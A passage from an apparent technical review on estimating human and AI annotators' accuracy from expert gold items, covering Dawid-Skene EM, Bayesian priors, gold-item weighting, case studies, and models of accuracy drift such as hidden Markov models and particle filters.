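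One gold item in six is probably too many for most workers. In the main simulations, diligent workers had a 1% chance of lapsing after each question. In CIFAR-10H, Mou and colleagues found 18 large falls across about 514,000 labels, or one per 29,000. Even if their comparison of halves missed nine lapses out of ten, lapses would be almost 30 times rarer than in the simulations. Testing more after a mistake makes sense at any lapse rate, but the routine testing rate should depend on how often workers lapse.

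### Random or chosen items

Sending experts only the items on which A, B and C disagree would ruin the accuracy estimates in the running example. It would save experts from checking labels that are probably right, but leaving out the items that all three got right makes each annotator look less accurate. The three disagree on 46% of the items in the first half, and B is right on only 47% of those. B would therefore receive a negative weight, despite being 75% accurate over all the items. The same would happen to C, while A would appear to be 90% accurate instead of 95%.

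To remove this bias, experts can also label a random sample of the unanimous items, and the requester can weight each group by its share of the data. B is right on 99.4% of the unanimous items in the first half, so the weighted estimate is

0.4625 × 46.6% + 0.5375 × 99.4% = 75.0%.

With these weights, having experts label mostly disagreements can save them a lot of time. If they label 20 random disagreements and five random unanimous items from the first half, the standard error of B's estimated accuracy is 5.5 points. With 25 items drawn at random from the whole half, it would be 8.7 points, and getting it down to 5.5 would take about 63 items. In the second half, the same split gives a standard error of 8.1 points, hardly better than random choice, because unanimous labels are wrong more often there and five items are too few to measure how often. If experts labeled no unanimous items,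 they would also miss any mistake that all the annotators share.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give a general correction for items chosen one at a time. Suppose experts label M of N items, and the m-th choice had probability q of being picked from the N−m+1 items that were left. If the annotator got that item wrong, the error counts with weight

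v = 1 + (N−M)/(N−m) × ( 1/((N−m+1)q) − 1 ).

Adding up the weighted errors and dividing by M gives an unbiased estimate of the annotator's error rate. When every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N−m+1) and the weight is 1. Items more likely than average to be picked count for less, and less likely items count for more.

The correction works only if every remaining item has some chance of being picked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time and following the preferred rule otherwise. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses a similar mixture, choosing uncertain items more often but still giving every item some chance.

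But reweighting can make an estimate noisier. An item with a tenth of the average chance of selection counts almost ten times as much if it is picked, so a single unexpected error on that item can change the result a lot. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found this problem in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* when estimating a politician's approval rating from survey data. They used a model to predict people's answers and surveyed the people whose predicted answers were least certain. When the model's uncertainty scores were poor, the estimates were less precise than with random selection. Their solution is to mix uncertainty-based and random selection in proportions designed to do at least as well as random selection alone.

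The evidence is mixed on whether choosing which items experts label, rather than picking them at random, is worth the extra effort. *Active Testing* (2021) reports much more precise estimates of a model's accuracy from fewer labels. But *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) compared purely random choice with an equal mix of random and uncertainty-based choice on four datasets, and random choice gave margins of error about as small, and often smaller. Random choice is the safer default unless there is good reason to think the votes or uncertainty scores show where the errors are.

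Rare classes are one such reason. If 1% of items are yes, as with cancers in the mammogram studies, experts would have to label about 2,500 random items to find 25 yes cases. Experts can find yes cases faster by checking more of the items that at least one annotator called yes, but they still need a sample of the other items, and weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Otherwise the result can be meaningless. For example, if experts check only items that A called yes, A's measured sensitivity is always 100%.

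### Choosing items to find the best annotator

Choosing which items experts label is more promising when the aim is to find the best annotator, rather than to measure exactly how accurate each one is. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method for choosing among trained models that have all labelled the same items. CODA describes each model by a confusion matrix, as in Dawid-Skene, and initially estimates the matrix from how well the model agrees with the consensus. It uses these matrices to calculate the probability that each model is the best. An expert then labels the item expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and CODA updates the matrices and repeats the process.

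Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks. After each of the first 100 expert labels, they measured how far the chosen model's accuracy fell short of the best model's, then added up these gaps. CODA had the smallest total on 18 tasks. On more than half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to settle on a model within one percentage point of the best.

On two tasks, CODA did worse than choosing items at random, with totals 2.3 and 6.1 times as large. In both tasks, one class was much more common than the other. In the first, detecting toxic comments, the best model was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one. CODA at first overestimated how common the rare class was, so it underrated this model.

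CODA would also need changes to handle drift, because it assumes that each model's confusion matrix is fixed. In the running example, A is the best annotator in the first half and the worst in the second. CODA also gives no chance of selection to any item except the highest-scoring one, so the method of Farquhar and colleagues cannot turn its results into unbiased accuracy estimates.

### A schedule for 50 expert labels

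For a job like the running example, with 1,000 items and 50 expert labels, a reasonable plan is:

1. Label 10 random items from the first 100.
2. Label 30 more over the remaining 900, one at a random position in each block of 30.
3. Keep 10 in reserve for when an annotator seems to have changed.

The first ten gold items can reveal that an annotator has misunderstood the task or swapped the two labels, but they can't reliably separate a 75% accurate annotator from a guesser, who would get six or more right 38% of the time. The next thirty are spread randomly over the whole run, which makes it harder for annotators to guess which items are gold. Experts check the first 100 items three times as often as the rest, so an average over the whole run should give each later gold item three times the weight of an early one.

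For an annotator who is usually 95% accurate, two errors within four consecutive gold items is a sensible alarm. If A's accuracy stayed at 95%, the chance of a false alarm during the first half would be about one in eight. After A's accuracy fell to 55%, the alarm would take about five gold items on average to go off, or roughly 140 items of work. If the final labels had to go out immediately, copying A during that delay would produce about 30 more wrong labels than majority vote, compared with 109 more if nobody ever noticed the fall.

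When the alarm goes off, the experts should label ten random items from A's most recent work. An annotator who is still 95% accurate would get seven or fewer right only about 1% of the time, while one who has fallen to 55% would do so 90% of the time. This alarm would go off too often for B and C, who at 75% accuracy would make two errors in four gold items about a quarter of the time. For them, it is better to compare longer periods, though only large changes will show.

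If all the votes are in before the experts start, delay is not a concern. The experts can spread the first 40 labels over the whole run and use the last ten near any point where an annotator's record seems to change. The requester can then recalculate all the final labels with the new weights.

The plan differs slightly for an AI annotator because it can label the same items again. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning the model on a fixed set of roughly 30 to 100 items, drawn from all the periods in the data, whenever one of several predefined triggers occurs. Researchers decide beforehand how much change they will accept. Using the same items each time removes differences in difficulty between samples, so it can reveal smaller changes than new gold items would. Researchers still need expert labels for the set to tell whether the model has become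 more or less accurate. Whether the annotators are people or AI, measuring the accuracy of the final labels requires additional gold items that nobody has used to set the weights.

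## Estimating fixed accuracies from votes and expert labels together

The Dawid-Skene model estimates annotators' accuracies from both the expert labels and the annotators' agreement with each other. In the running example, it uses the votes of A, B and C on all 1,000 items, while scoring them only on the 50 gold items would discard the information in the other 950. The model assumes that each annotator's confusion matrix never changes, and models with changing accuracy build on it.

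### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer.

The model describes how the votes come about. Each item belongs to class k with probability fₖ, the frequency of that class. Each annotator j then chooses label l with probability Cⱼ(k, l), an entry in row k of that annotator's confusion matrix. Given the true class, the annotators choose independently. If xᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i, the probability of all the votes is

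L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ fₖ ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(k, xᵢⱼ).

The inner product runs over the annotators who labelled item i, so no annotator has to label every item. The sum over k covers every class that could have produced the votes, since the true class is unknown. Fitting the model means finding the frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize L.

With K classes, each annotator's confusion matrix has K(K−1) free entries, which is two for a yes/no task and 90 for a ten-class task. Ninety is a lot to estimate from an annotator who has labelled 30 items. A simpler version gives each annotator a single accuracy, as the log-odds rule does.

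### Fitting the model with EM

If we knew the true classes, we could find the confusion matrices by counting. If we knew the confusion matrices, we could find the probable classes with Bayes' rule. EM alternates between the two. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, a software package for crowdsourced labels, list these steps:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's class.
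2. Estimate the class frequencies and confusion matrices by counting, as if the guesses were true.
3. Use those estimates to calculate each item's posterior, the probability Tᵢₖ that item i belongs to class k:

   Tᵢₖ = fₖ ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(k, xᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₘ fₘ ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(m, xᵢⱼ).

4. Count again, but let each item contribute to every class in proportion to its posterior. The new fₖ is the average of Tᵢₖ over all items. The new Cⱼ(k, l) is the sum of Tᵢₖ over the items that annotator j labelled l, divided by the sum of Tᵢₖ over all the items that j labelled.
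5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until L stops rising.

An item with a 70% posterior probability of yes counts as 0.7 of a yes item and 0.3 of a no item. At the end, the requester has a probability for each label and a confusion matrix for each annotator.

In the first half of the running example, A is right 95% of the time, and B and C are each right 75% of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each annotator has one accuracy, the classes are equally common, and the votes come in exactly their expected proportions. All three then agree on 53.75% of items. A disagrees with the other two on 8.75%, and B and C each do so on 18.75%.

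Under majority vote, A counts as wrong whenever B and C both disagree with A. The initial accuracy estimates are 91.3% for A and 81.3% for B and C. In the next round, when B and C both disagree with A, A's vote multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.9125/0.0875, or 10.4, and the votes of B and C together divide them by 18.8. The posterior probability that A is right is then 10.4/(10.4 + 18.8), or 36%.

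| Round | Posterior that A is right when B and C disagree with A | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (majority vote) | 0% | 91.3% | 81.3% |
| 1 | 36% | 90.8% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 44% | 91.3% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 51% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| 8 | 57% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Limit | 68% | 95.0% | 75.0% |

In round 4, A's label becomes more probable than the one B and C share, so the final labels switch from majority vote to copying A, without using any gold items. The later rounds change the estimates very little, but stopping at round 3 would have kept majority vote, which is the wrong rule here. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" method.

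### Fixing the gold items at their expert labels

Adding gold items changes only step 3. If an expert has put item i in class k, Tᵢₖ stays at 1 and the item's other posteriors stay at 0 in every round. Sheshadri and Lease, in *SQUARE*, a benchmark of aggregation methods, describe this as fixing known labels in EM and note that it also works for several related models.

The expert labels change the annotators' estimated accuracies, which in turn change the posteriors of items that no expert has labeled. Carpenter (2011), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*, points out that the same model applies whether the true classes are known for none, some or all of the items.

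### Priors as imaginary gold items

Plain counting gives unreliable accuracy estimates for annotators with little data. Someone who has labelled two gold items and got both right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and so an infinite log-odds weight that would outvote everyone else combined.

The Bayesian version prevents this by adding imaginary results before the real ones. Each row of a confusion matrix gets a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one. Its parameters aₖₗ work like earlier observations, as if the annotator had already given label l to aₖₗ items of class k. After the data are in, the estimate is

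Cⱼ(k, l) = (aₖₗ + Gⱼₖₗ + Nⱼₖₗ) ÷ (the same sum over all labels l).

Here Gⱼₖₗ is the number of times annotator j gave label l to gold items of class k, and Nⱼₖₗ is the same count over the other items, with each item weighted by its posterior probability of being class k.

Suppose the prior for an annotator's sensitivity is worth three right answers and one wrong. The annotator gets 10 of the 12 yes items in the gold set right. Based on the posteriors, the other items include an expected 90 yes items, of which the annotator got an expected 60.5 right. The estimated sensitivity is (3 + 10 + 60.5)/(4 + 12 + 90), or 69%. Fixing the gold labels inside EM gives the same estimate as adding the gold results to the prior and fitting only the other items, because the counts add up to the same totals. With this prior, the person who got both of their two gold items right has an estimated accuracy of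 83% and a weight of 1.61.

*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) fits this version with variational Bayes, which alternates like EM but estimates a distribution for each confusion matrix instead of a single best value. Carpenter estimates the prior itself from the crowd. An annotator's estimated sensitivity and specificity are then close to the crowd's average after five labels, and depend almost entirely on the annotator's own record after thousands.

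### What gold items add

Votes alone cannot distinguish a set of accuracies p from one in which every annotator's accuracy is 1−p, but gold items can. With full confusion matrices the problem is more general, because the votes don't identify which class is which. Suppose 20% of items are yes and every annotator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. The votes would look the same if 80% of items were yes and every annotator had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 10%. With three classes, there are six equivalent solutions, one for each way of assigning the class names.

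Starting from majority vote leads to the solution in which the majority is usually right. That assumption is safe for most crowds, but not when most annotators have misunderstood the question. A few gold items are enough to check it. If three annotators are each 75% accurate, there is about a 98% chance that most of their 15 votes on five gold items will be right.

EM should also start from the annotators' accuracies on the gold items. Fixing the gold items' posteriors makes the true solution fit better than its mirror image, but EM can still stop at the mirror image, depending on where it starts, because every small change from there makes the fit worse. In the first half of the running example, A would get about 24 of 25 gold items right, and B and C about 19 each. Starting from those scores, EM gives A's label a posterior of 71% in the first round when B and C disagree with it, and avoids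 the slow progress from a majority-vote start.

Gold items matter most when each item has few votes. With one vote per item, there is no agreement between annotators to learn from. If the same two annotators label every item, their agreement rate gives one equation for two unknown accuracies. A and B agree on 72.5% of items in the first half, which fits accuracies of 95% for A and 75% for B, but also 85% and 82%. If gold items show that A is 95% accurate, the agreement rate implies that B is 75% accurate.

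Even with three votes per item, agreement gives more precise accuracy estimates for some annotators than for others. The votes on 500 items in the first half give a standard error of 3.4 points for A's accuracy and 2.6 points for B's. Using 25 gold items alone gives standard errors of 4.4 points for A and 8.7 for B. The votes on 500 items are therefore as informative as about 270 gold items for B, but only about 40 for A, because A is more accurate than the other annotators and their errors make agreement with them a less precise measure of A's accuracy. Gold items add the most information about the best annotators, whose weights matter most.

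### When the votes outweigh the experts

Fixing a gold item guarantees only that this item has the right label. It does not guarantee that the annotators' estimated accuracies will match their results on gold items. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 items, is right on 40 of the 50 gold items, and matches the inferred labels on 600 of the other 950. The pooled estimate is

(40 + 600) / (50 + 950) = 64%,

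although the gold items alone give 80%. The experts' labels carry 5% of the weight because they cover 5% of the items. The annotator's log-odds weight falls from 1.39 to 0.58.

The annotator's accuracy is 80% on the gold items, with a standard error of 5.7 points, but 17 points lower when measured against the inferred labels. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Either the annotator does better on gold items than on others, or many of the inferred labels are wrong. Inferred labels can be wrong when the other annotators make the same errors, and EM then counts this annotator's correct votes as mistakes. The lower accuracy estimate also reduces this annotator's weight, so the next round's labels depend more on the others, which reinforces the error.

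One remedy is to count every gold item λ times:

accuracy = (40λ + 600) / (50λ + 950).

With the 600 held fixed, the estimate rises to 69% when λ is 10 and to 72% when λ is 19, the value at which the gold items and the others have equal weight. It approaches 80% as λ grows.

The right λ depends on how biased the inferred labels are. Gold items give an unbiased but noisy estimate. The inferred labels give a precise estimate that may be off by some amount b. If the two errors are independent, the combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the gold items a share of

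(b² + v²) / (b² + v² + s²),

where s is the standard error of the gold estimate and v that of the other one. For an annotator with 80% accuracy, s is 5.7 points for 50 items and v is 1.3 points for 950.

| Bias from the inferred labels | Best share for the gold items | Times to count each gold item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 |
| 2 points | 15% | 3 |
| 5 points | 45% | 16 |
| 10 points | 76% | 60 |

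Ordinary Dawid-Skene, which sets λ to 1, is therefore right only if the inferred labels introduce no bias. A bias of five points is enough to justify counting each gold item 16 times. Nobody knows the bias in advance, but a 17-point gap between the two estimates suggests that it is large, in which case it is better to rely almost entirely on the gold items.

Counting gold items more than once assumes that they resemble the other items, that the experts are right, and that annotators take no special care over them. If the experts labelled mainly difficult items, a high λ biases the estimates for the whole dataset. Repeated counting also makes the estimates look too certain. Counting 50 gold items 19 times would make their standard error appear to be 1.3 points, although it is still 5.7. A requester who needs accurate margins of error should calculate them from the real number of gold items.

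### Results from real projects

Tang and Lease (2011), in *Semi-Supervised Consensus Labeling for Crowdsourcing*, added gold items to a Dawid-Skene-style model for crowd workers, who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. In the version of the data that Sheshadri and Lease describe, 722 workers gave 18,479 labels to 3,275 pairs of queries and pages, and majority vote was right on only 64.8% of the pairs. On average, each pair had between five and six labels, and each worker gave about 26.

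Braylan and colleagues cite this work as one of three studies in which even a few gold items improved accuracy. In their own tests on harder tasks, such as marking passages of text, gold items helped most when labels were sparse and the spread of workers' errors made it difficult to judge ability from votes alone.

Carpenter's study used a larger set from the same collection, with 19,033 pairs and 762 workers. Gold labels were available for 2,275 pairs, which received about 15% of the votes. The results show why the majority did so badly. Among 16 workers Carpenter examined individually, the two busiest gave 3,255 and 7,438 labels, and one always answered "relevant" while the other always answered "irrelevant".

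Majority vote counts labels from workers who always give the same answer or answer at random, but these labels have no effect in the Dawid-Skene model, even without a special rule to exclude them. A worker who always answers "relevant" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. That answer is equally likely whether or not the item is relevant, so it multiplies the odds of relevance by one. The same holds for a worker who answers at random.

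Simpson and colleagues tested their version on Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, in which volunteers examine images for exploding stars. Volunteers scored each image as very unlikely, possibly or very likely to show a supernova, and later measurements of the object's light showed whether it was one. The model used a confusion matrix for each volunteer, with two rows for the true classes and three columns for the scores. This helped because volunteers used the scale differently. Some rarely chose the top score even for real supernovae, and others almost never chose the lowest.

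In a test with 963 images and 1,705 volunteers, the model separated supernovae from other objects far better than the volunteers' average score did. A rule that reduced a volunteer's weight after each mistake was only slightly better than the average score. But the model had the true labels for four fifths of the images, so the test only shows how well confusion matrices work with many gold items.

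Researchers can also use gold items to reject poor work before fitting a model. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) relabelled 15,446 short video clips to make VGGSounder, a test set for AI models that process sound and video together. Four experts first labelled 417 clips. Paid workers then received clips in batches of 20, with two of the experts' clips hidden in each batch. If the labels for the hidden clips scored below 25% on F1, which penalises both missed and false labels, the team discarded the batch and had it redone. They then merged the remaining labels with Dawid-Skene.

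Screening like this avoids the problem of outvoted experts, because a rejected batch has no influence on the estimates. But it is crude, since two clips give little evidence about a worker and a threshold of 25% removes only very poor work. Most of the weighting therefore still depends on agreement.

### Two AI annotators and 400 gold items

Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) made greater use of gold items in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, a study of how programmers use AI. They collected 35,278 comments in which programmers mentioned using an AI tool. Two language models labeled each comment with the type of task, such as writing new code or fixing a bug, and the type of help the AI had given. The models disagreed on the type of task for a third of the comments and on the type of help for 43%.

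The researchers used 400 of 500 hand-labelled comments to set the starting class frequencies and confusion matrices, then ran EM with a Dirichlet prior that favoured correct answers. On the other 100, they measured agreement between the final labels and the human ones with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement was 0.70 for the type of task and 0.81 for the type of help. These results look respectable, since the two human annotators had agreed with each other at 0.76 and 0.66 before discussing their differences. But the researchers report no comparison with either language model alone, or with EM without the hand-labelled comments.

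With only two annotators, the votes alone cannot determine the annotators' confusion matrices. The type of task had seven possible labels, including one for comments that did not really refer to using AI (false positives). Two annotators and seven labels give 49 possible pairs of votes, and so 48 independent frequencies, but the model has 90 unknowns. Many different sets of confusion matrices fit equally well, and the one EM reaches depends on the starting point and the prior. The gold items were therefore essential, and a third language model would probably have helped as well.

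Even so, the votes seem to have outweighed the gold items. In the hand-labelled sample, about 4% of comments concerned improvements to existing code and 5% concerned bugs. In the final labels, the shares were 14.6% and 1.4%. In a random sample of 500, a share that small would typically vary by only about one point by chance. The percentages are approximate because the published hand counts for task types add up to 544, but this is far from enough to explain the gap. A random sample labelled by people is better evidence of how common a class is, and the language models may have overused the label for improvements. Al Mujahid and colleagues instead take the 14.6% as a sign that programmers often use AI to improve code.

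This could happen because the 400 gold items set only where EM began. In the procedure as described, almost nothing held the class frequencies near their starting values after that. Their prior was worth far less than one imaginary comment per class, and the prior for each model's confusion matrix only about five per class. Fixing the gold items' posteriors would have helped only a little because 400 items are about 1% of the data. Counting those items more than once, or fixing the class frequencies at their values in the sample, would have had more effect.

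The gold items also seem to have included no false positives, since the researchers removed 173 false positives from the hand-labelled sample and replaced them with other comments. EM later marked 7,697 comments, over a fifth of the total, as false positives. The researchers could not use the gold items to estimate how well the language models recognised this class, or the 100 held-out comments to test it.

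### A simulated comparison with simpler rules

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) used simulation, where the true label of every item is known, to compare three rules for combining yes/no votes on whether a product belonged in a category. None of the rules used gold items. In each of 60 runs, 12 simulated annotators labelled 1,500 items, and each item received three, five or seven votes. Five annotators were 85–97% accurate, five were 58–72% accurate, and two were 35–50% accurate, which is at or below chance.

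Dawid-Skene's accuracy was six to seven percentage points higher than majority vote's. The advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when Beskorovainyi removed the two worst annotators. It grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators wrongly answered no more often than they wrongly answered yes, because Dawid-Skene's confusion matrices can represent that difference, unlike a vote count.

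The third rule came from a production system. Each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 for each vote that matches the weighted consensus and falls by 0.1 for each that does not, within limits of 0 and 2. With three votes per item, this rule did no better than majority vote, and with seven it was only about two points better. The weight of anyone who agrees with the consensus more than half the time eventually drifts up to the limit, so strong and mediocre annotators both typically finished with a weight of 2. By contrast, the log-odds rule gives an annotator with 91% accuracy almost four times the weight of one with 65%.

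Better labels also produced better classifiers. Beskorovainyi trained a simple text classifier on each set of labels and tested it against the true labels. With three votes per item, its F1 score was 0.956 after majority vote and 0.973 after Dawid-Skene, compared with 0.997 when trained on perfect labels. A weaker classifier, which used only whole words, gained less than 0.01 at any number of votes, because its limitations mattered more than the errors in its training labels.

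These gains are probably close to the best that Dawid-Skene can achieve with such annotators, because the simulation generated votes as the model assumes, with fixed accuracies and independent errors. Annotators also labelled at least 375 items each on average, compared with 26 for the workers in Tang and Lease's data. The comparison is stronger evidence against the production rule, because the rule failed even under these favourable conditions.

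### A fixed model in the running example

Dawid-Skene cannot represent the fall in A's accuracy. Over the whole run, every pair of annotators agrees on 62.5% of items. Three annotators who were always 75% accurate would agree exactly as often, so EM estimates 75% for all three. This is correct for B and C, but for A it is 20 points too low in the first half and 20 points too high in the second.

The requester cannot detect the mistake by pooling the gold items, because A matches about 38 of the 50 expert labels, or 76%. The votes and the expert labels lead to the same wrong answer, so giving the gold items more weight would not correct it.

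Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem either. All three annotators agree on 43.75% of items, and each is the odd one out on 18.75%, the same rates as for three steady annotators. The posteriors are also correct on average. When A disagrees with B and C, the model gives B and C's label a probability of 75%, and that label is right 75% of the time over the whole run. However, it is right 32% of the time in the first half and 88% in the second.

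With equal weights, the final labels are those of majority vote, which is only 1.5 points worse than using weights that follow A's change. The 75% estimate would do more harm if the requester used it to decide whether to keep paying A. More items of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the change, because the order of the items is the only evidence of it and the Dawid-Skene likelihood does not depend on that order.

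## Estimating accuracies that change over time

In the running example, annotator A labels about 24 of the 25 gold items correctly in the first half and about 14 of 25 in the second. These results are about 500 times as probable if A's accuracy falls from 95% to 55% halfway through as they are if it is always 75%. Dawid-Skene does not use this evidence, but models of drift do. For every item, they first make the previous estimate of the annotator's accuracy less certain, because the annotator may have changed since the last item, and then update it with the new labels.

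The update has much the same form in most of them. Let q be the probability that the annotator's label is right, judging only from the other votes on the item. For a yes/no task with equally common classes, an annotator with accuracy p would produce the observed votes with a probability proportional to

qp + (1−q)(1−p).

On a gold item, the expert's label replaces the other votes, so q is 1 or 0, and the expression becomes p if A is right and 1−p if A is wrong. When B and C, both 75% accurate, vote against A on a non-gold item, q is 0.1. When they disagree with each other, q is 0.5 and the expression is the same for every p, so the item gives no information about A's accuracy. The methods differ mainly in the first step, which depends on the assumed kind of drift.

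### Discounted counts

The simplest method keeps running totals of each annotator's right labels R and wrong labels W. It shrinks both by a factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new item:

R ← γR + r, W ← γW + (1−r), accuracy = R/(R+W).

On a gold item, r is 1 if the annotator's label matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. On other items, r is the posterior probability that the label is right given all the votes, including the annotator's own. If annotator A's current estimated accuracy is 95% and B and C vote against A, r is 0.68.

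An item k steps back has weight γᵏ, and the weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so the estimate effectively averages about ten items with a discount γ of 0.9 and about a hundred with 0.99. After a sudden change in accuracy, an estimate with a discount of 0.9 closes half the gap to the new accuracy in about seven items. A lower discount also makes the estimate noisier. At 0.9, the standard error is 10 points for an annotator with a steady accuracy of 75%. One error on a gold item lowers an estimate of 95% to 85.5%, which is below the 90% at which copying A stops being the best rule, and it takes four right answers to bring the estimate back above 90%.

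The discount also has to suit the spacing of the gold items. If one item in 20 is gold and the requester applies a discount of 0.9 at every item, each gold item keeps only 12% of its weight by the time the next one arrives. With a discount of 0.995 per item, the estimate depends mainly on the last 200 or so items, ten of them gold. The other 190 can still outweigh the expert labels, as in the fixed model, and counting gold items more than once helps here too.

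Some systems use even simpler running scores. Beskorovainyi tested a production rule that moves an annotator's weight up or down by 0.1 after each vote. The operators used it because they needed a single auditable number for each annotator. This rule would miss A's fall completely, because even at 55% accuracy A agrees with the majority on 71% of items, which would keep A's weight near its upper limit. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) also uses a light trust score rather than a full probabilistic model, for systems that evaluate the output of AI models.

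Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, describe their method, LAonepass, as a dynamic model, but it has no discount. It processes the tasks one at a time, adds up the estimated accuracies of the workers behind each answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. It then updates each worker's accuracy to

(C + 1)/(t + 2),

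where C counts the worker's labels that matched the chosen answers over t tasks. This is an average over the worker's whole history. After 500 tasks, one more can move it by only about 0.2 points. Time in LAonepass is also just the task's index, not the order in which a worker did the tasks, so a worker's last label counts as early if it happens to be for task 3.

Yang and colleagues tested LAonepass without gold items on 20 real datasets of 1,720 to 569,282 labels. It had the fourth-highest average accuracy of ten methods. A version that makes a second pass through the labels, using the final estimates of the workers' accuracies, came second. It took about five seconds on the largest dataset, compared with 4.5 hours for the most accurate method. But they shuffled the tasks before each run, which removes any drift, so the results support LAonepass as a fast method for steady workers. In the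 running example, LAonepass would do no better than majority vote, because B and C's accuracies always add up to more than A's.

### A hidden Markov model with two states

A hidden Markov model assumes that the annotator is always in one of a few states, which nobody observes directly, and occasionally switches between them. Suppose A is either good, with 95% accuracy, or poor, with 55%. Let g be the current belief that A is good, s the chance of switching from good to poor before the next item, and u the chance of switching back. The two steps are

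g′ = (1−s)g + u(1−g),

odds of good = g′/(1−g′) × (0.95q + 0.05(1−q)) ÷ (0.55q + 0.45(1−q)).

The new belief g is these odds divided by one plus the odds. The log-odds weight for the next item uses A's expected accuracy, 0.55 + 0.40g.

Suppose g, the probability that an annotator is currently good, starts at 0.9, which gives odds of nine to one. A good annotator makes an error 5% of the time and a poor one 45%, so an error on a gold item divides the odds by nine. Ignoring switches between good and poor from one item to the next, one error lowers g to 0.5 and a second lowers it to 0.1. Expected accuracy falls from 91% to 75% and then to 59%. It takes about four right answers to offset one error.

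Non-gold items change the belief in the same way, but by less, because B and C may be the ones who are wrong. The table shows how a single item changes a belief of 0.9.

| Observation | Odds of good multiplied by | New belief | A's expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold item, A right | 1.73 | 0.94 | 93% |
| Gold item, A wrong | 0.11 | 0.50 | 75% |
| B and C both agree with A | 1.59 | 0.93 | 92% |
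| B and C both disagree with A | 0.30 | 0.73 | 84% |
| B and C disagree with each other | 1.00 | 0.90 | 91% |

Once A has become poor, an average gold item provides as much evidence of the change as 3.7 ordinary items. But there are 19 ordinary items for every gold one, so the votes provide about five times as much evidence as the expert labels. Starting from a belief of 0.99 that A is still good, the votes alone would bring A's expected accuracy below 90% in fewer than 20 items on average. The expert labels alone would take around 100 items, counting both gold and ordinary ones. The votes work this quickly only if B's and C's accuracies are known and their errors are independent. If B and C began to make the same mistakes, the model would wrongly lower its estimate of A's accuracy.

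Bragg and colleagues' adaptive testing program used a model of this kind with u set to zero, so in the model a worker who had lapsed never recovered. Two states suit a worker who suddenly becomes careless, like the CIFAR-10H worker who was nearly perfect for 120 images. They fit gradual fatigue less well, although a requester can add states in between.

### Filtering and smoothing

Filtering, which is what the equations above do, estimates accuracy at each moment from the items up to that point. Smoothing also uses the items that came afterwards. It needs a second pass, from the last item back to the first, which calculates how probable the later evidence is for each state. Writing ℓ(p) for the expression qp + (1−q)(1−p) on the next item, and b′ for the values already calculated at that item,

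b(good) = (1−s) ℓ(0.95) b′(good) + s ℓ(0.55) b′(poor),

b(poor) = u ℓ(0.95) b′(good) + (1−u) ℓ(0.55) b′(poor).

Both values start at 1 after the last item. The smoothed odds of good are the filtered odds multiplied by b(good)/b(poor).

Suppose A makes a first error on a gold item, and the filtered belief that A is reliable is then 0.5. If A gets the next four gold items right, the smoothed belief for the time of the error rises to 0.9, and the error looks like bad luck. If A gets the next gold item wrong too, the smoothed belief falls to 0.1. The filtered belief for that time is 0.5 in both cases because it uses only the items up to the error.

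Requesters should smooth the accuracy estimates for a finished dataset because a filter always reacts late to a change. In the second half, wrongly copying A instead of taking the majority vote lowers the expected accuracy on each item by 22 percentage points. Over the delays above, this adds about four wrong labels if the model uses the votes and about 20 if it uses only gold items. Smoothing can prevent most of these errors because A's mistakes after item 520 also lower the estimate of A's accuracy for items 501 to 520. It also improves the estimates at the start of the run, where a filter has little information besides its prior.

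If labels have to go out immediately, or the requester is choosing whom to ask next, only filtering is possible. If a short delay is acceptable, the requester can hold each label back for, say, 50 items and use those items to smooth the accuracy estimates.

### The particle filter

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, by Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), lets accuracy take any value instead of just two. They assumed a random walk, in which accuracy at each step equals accuracy at the previous step plus a random change. According to *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021), these changes are normally distributed with mean zero and a known variance shared by all annotators.

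There is no simple formula for the resulting posterior, so a particle filter represents it with a large set of guesses, or particles, each with a weight. A basic version for yes/no labels does the following at each item:

1. Move every particle by a random amount drawn from the assumed distribution of changes.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by qp + (1−q)(1−p), where p is the accuracy that the particle represents.
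3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, replace the set with copies drawn in proportion to the weights.

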